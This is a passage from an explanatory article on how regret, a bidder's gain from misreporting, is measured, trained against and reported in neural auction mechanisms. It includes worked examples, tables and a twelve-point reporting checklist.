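For example, with a limit of 0.035 and a margin of 0.010, the auctioneer accepts predictions of up to 0.025. The method works even if the second model predicts badly, though the auctioneer then has to reject more auctions.

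| Bidders and items | Largest regret without the rule | Limit | Largest regret accepted | Auctions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 89.2% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 94.4% |
| 3 and 5 | 0.121 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 93.4% |

The guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the proof bounds the chance that an auction is both accepted and over the limit, rather than the share of accepted auctions that are over the limit. The difference hardly matters if the rule accepts 94.4% of auctions, since at most 1.06% of those accepted could be over the limit. If the rule accepted only 5%, up to a fifth of the accepted auctions could be over the limit.

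A more serious problem is that the decision to accept depends on the bids. If a rejected auction sells nothing, a bidder whose honest bid leads to a rejection could gain by changing it until the rule accepts. The original auction's regret doesn't include this gain, so the analyst would have to search for misreports again with the rule in place.

The method is harder to apply to logs than to simulations. The new auctions have to resemble the ones in step 2, which is doubtful when advertisers and seasons change. Step 2 also needs true values, but logs contain only bids. The "actual" regret in step 2 comes from a search, which can miss most of the gain, as You and colleagues found.

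### When regret is also the training target

Many recent auctions use regret during training as well as in the final test. Qiu and colleagues train the network that sets prices to maximize, in simplified form,

revenue − λ · regret − (ρ/2) · regret².

The weights λ and ρ determine how much additional revenue offsets a given regret during training. With λ = 2 and ρ = 10, an increase in regret from 0 to 0.01 raises the penalty by 0.0205, so training favours the change if revenue rises by more than that. The regret that remains after training therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of weights.

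In *EGA-V2*, the goal is to maximize revenue while keeping the average regret over a sample of possible values at zero. Regret is never negative, so an average of exactly zero would mean no regret at any sampled value. But training normally only gets close to zero, and the average can be small even when a few regrets are large.

Training removes the gains that its own search finds, so a test with the same misreports is likely to understate how much a bidder could gain. The final test should use new auctions and a more thorough search. Qiu and colleagues tested only ten multiples of the honest bid, from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, including the honest bid itself. A winner that could keep its place by bidding 15% less, but not 20% less, would save 15%, but their test would show no gain.

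A single regret figure also gives a designer little idea of what to fix. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* looks for the cause of regret inside CITransNet, one of the neural auctions that You and colleagues tested. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal signals as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then strengthened or weakened each feature and watched how the auction changed.

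Of 512 features, 165 steadily moved an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's surplus. The researchers repeated the search for misreports after each change to these features. Strengthening a feature clearly raised regret in 26 cases and clearly lowered it in 17. Doubling either of two features linked to bidders' surplus and payments added about 0.03 to average regret.

Some of the other effects were statistically clear but tiny. None of the features linked to revenue added more than about 0.0002 each time its strength rose by the original amount. The regret is an average over two bidders, so an increase of 0.03 could mean 0.06 for one of them and nothing for the other. Since the search gives only a lower bound on regret, a feature might appear to raise regret because it makes profitable misreports easier to find. The method is promising for finding parts of a network to investigate, but bidders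 do not face the edited auctions.

### Whether any regret is negligible

No single percentage is negligible in every auction. One test, based on Dütting and colleagues' argument about the effort of finding a misreport, is whether the gain is worth that effort. An advertiser that spends $10 million a year could save $4,200 by misreporting if regret were 0.042% of its payments, and $1.33 million if it were 13.3%. The smaller saving probably isn't worth an engineer's time. But an agency with 500 such clients could save $2.1 million at the lower rate, and it would have to develop the bidding software only once.

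These sums are probably too high because they assume a bidder could collect the ex-post average. They still show why a threshold set for one advertiser may be too lax for a large intermediary.

A small gain for the bidder can also come with a larger loss for everybody else. Suppose C bids 7 instead of 4 in the GSP auction with A and B. A's surplus is 0.20 in the first slot and would be (10 − 7) × 0.07 = 0.21 in the second, so its regret is only 0.01, or 1% of the value it wins. If A bids 7.5 to collect that gain, the outcome changes as follows:

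| Per page view | All honest | A bids 7.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's surplus | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 |
| B's surplus | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Platform's revenue | 1.29 | 1.24 | −0.05 |
| Total value | 1.56 | 1.50 | −0.06 |

The platform loses five times as much as A gains. A platform that cares about revenue or ad placement should therefore also calculate how the best misreports would affect them.

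The revenue lost by removing the regret also matters. Maor Lotan and colleagues argue that exactly truthful auctions earn much less. For two bidders and two items, they list revenue of 0.42 for selling each item in Myerson's optimal auction, compared with 0.92 for their own method. But 0.42 appears to be the revenue from one item. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best reserve price is 0.5. Half the time, exactly one bidder is above the reserve and pays 0.5. A quarter of the time, both are above it and the winner pays 2/3 on average. Expected revenue is therefore 0.25 + 0.167 = 0.417 per item, or 0.83 for two. On this estimate, the truthful auction earns about 9% less than their method, not 54% less. The 0.92 also assumes that bidders stay honest even though they could gain by misreporting.

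In some settings, an auction may be exactly truthful without losing total value. Elahi and colleagues generate a set of possible feeds without looking at the bids, choose the one with the highest total value according to the bids, and charge VCG prices calculated over that set. Honest bidding is then optimal for every utility maximizer. In all their simulated settings, this auction achieved a higher total value than earlier auctions trained to keep regret low. If that holds on real traffic, it will be harder to defend accepting a regret of 10% in exchange for a better feed. A value maximizer could still gain by overbidding, as B can under VCG.

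A threshold must also exceed the measurement error, such as the false regret that faulty replays can produce. Liu and colleagues ran a first-price auction through the same code, which shows whether the test can detect a large regret. An auction that is truthful for the chosen type of bidder should also be run, because any regret the test measures there is error.

### What to report

1. **The data.** Give the dates, the number of auctions, bidders and winners, and how many auctions failed the unchanged replay. State whether the bids are real or simulated.
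2. **The bidder's objective.** Say whether bidders maximize utility or value, and where their true values or limits come from. Show how the result changes over a plausible range.
3. **The search.** List the misreports tried, or the search settings. If the search could have missed better misreports, call the result a lower bound.
4. **What stayed fixed.** Cover rivals' bids, budgets, reserve prices, features and the ranking model.
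5. **The bidder's information.** Say whether it chose its misreport separately for each auction with hindsight, once for each type of traffic, or once for everything.
6. **The formula.** Include the denominator, the treatment of losers and of winners who pay nothing, and whether the figure adds or averages the winners on a page.
7. **The weights.** If large and small advertisers differ much, give both the average per bidder and the average per unit of money.
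8. **The spread.** Give the mean, the median, a high percentile, the largest gain, and the share of bidders who could gain more than a stated amount. For value maximizers, do this separately for Ψ_v and Ψ_p.
9. **The margin of error.** The same advertisers appear in many auctions, so estimate it by resampling whole advertisers or whole days instead of single auctions.
10. **The comparisons.** Report the results for a first-price auction and for an auction known to be truthful for this type of bidder, using the same data and search.
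11. **Changes made for confidentiality.** If the published numbers are rescaled, say whether readers can still rely on their size or only on their order.
12. **The threshold.** If the report calls a regret small, state the limit, the reason for it, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the results.
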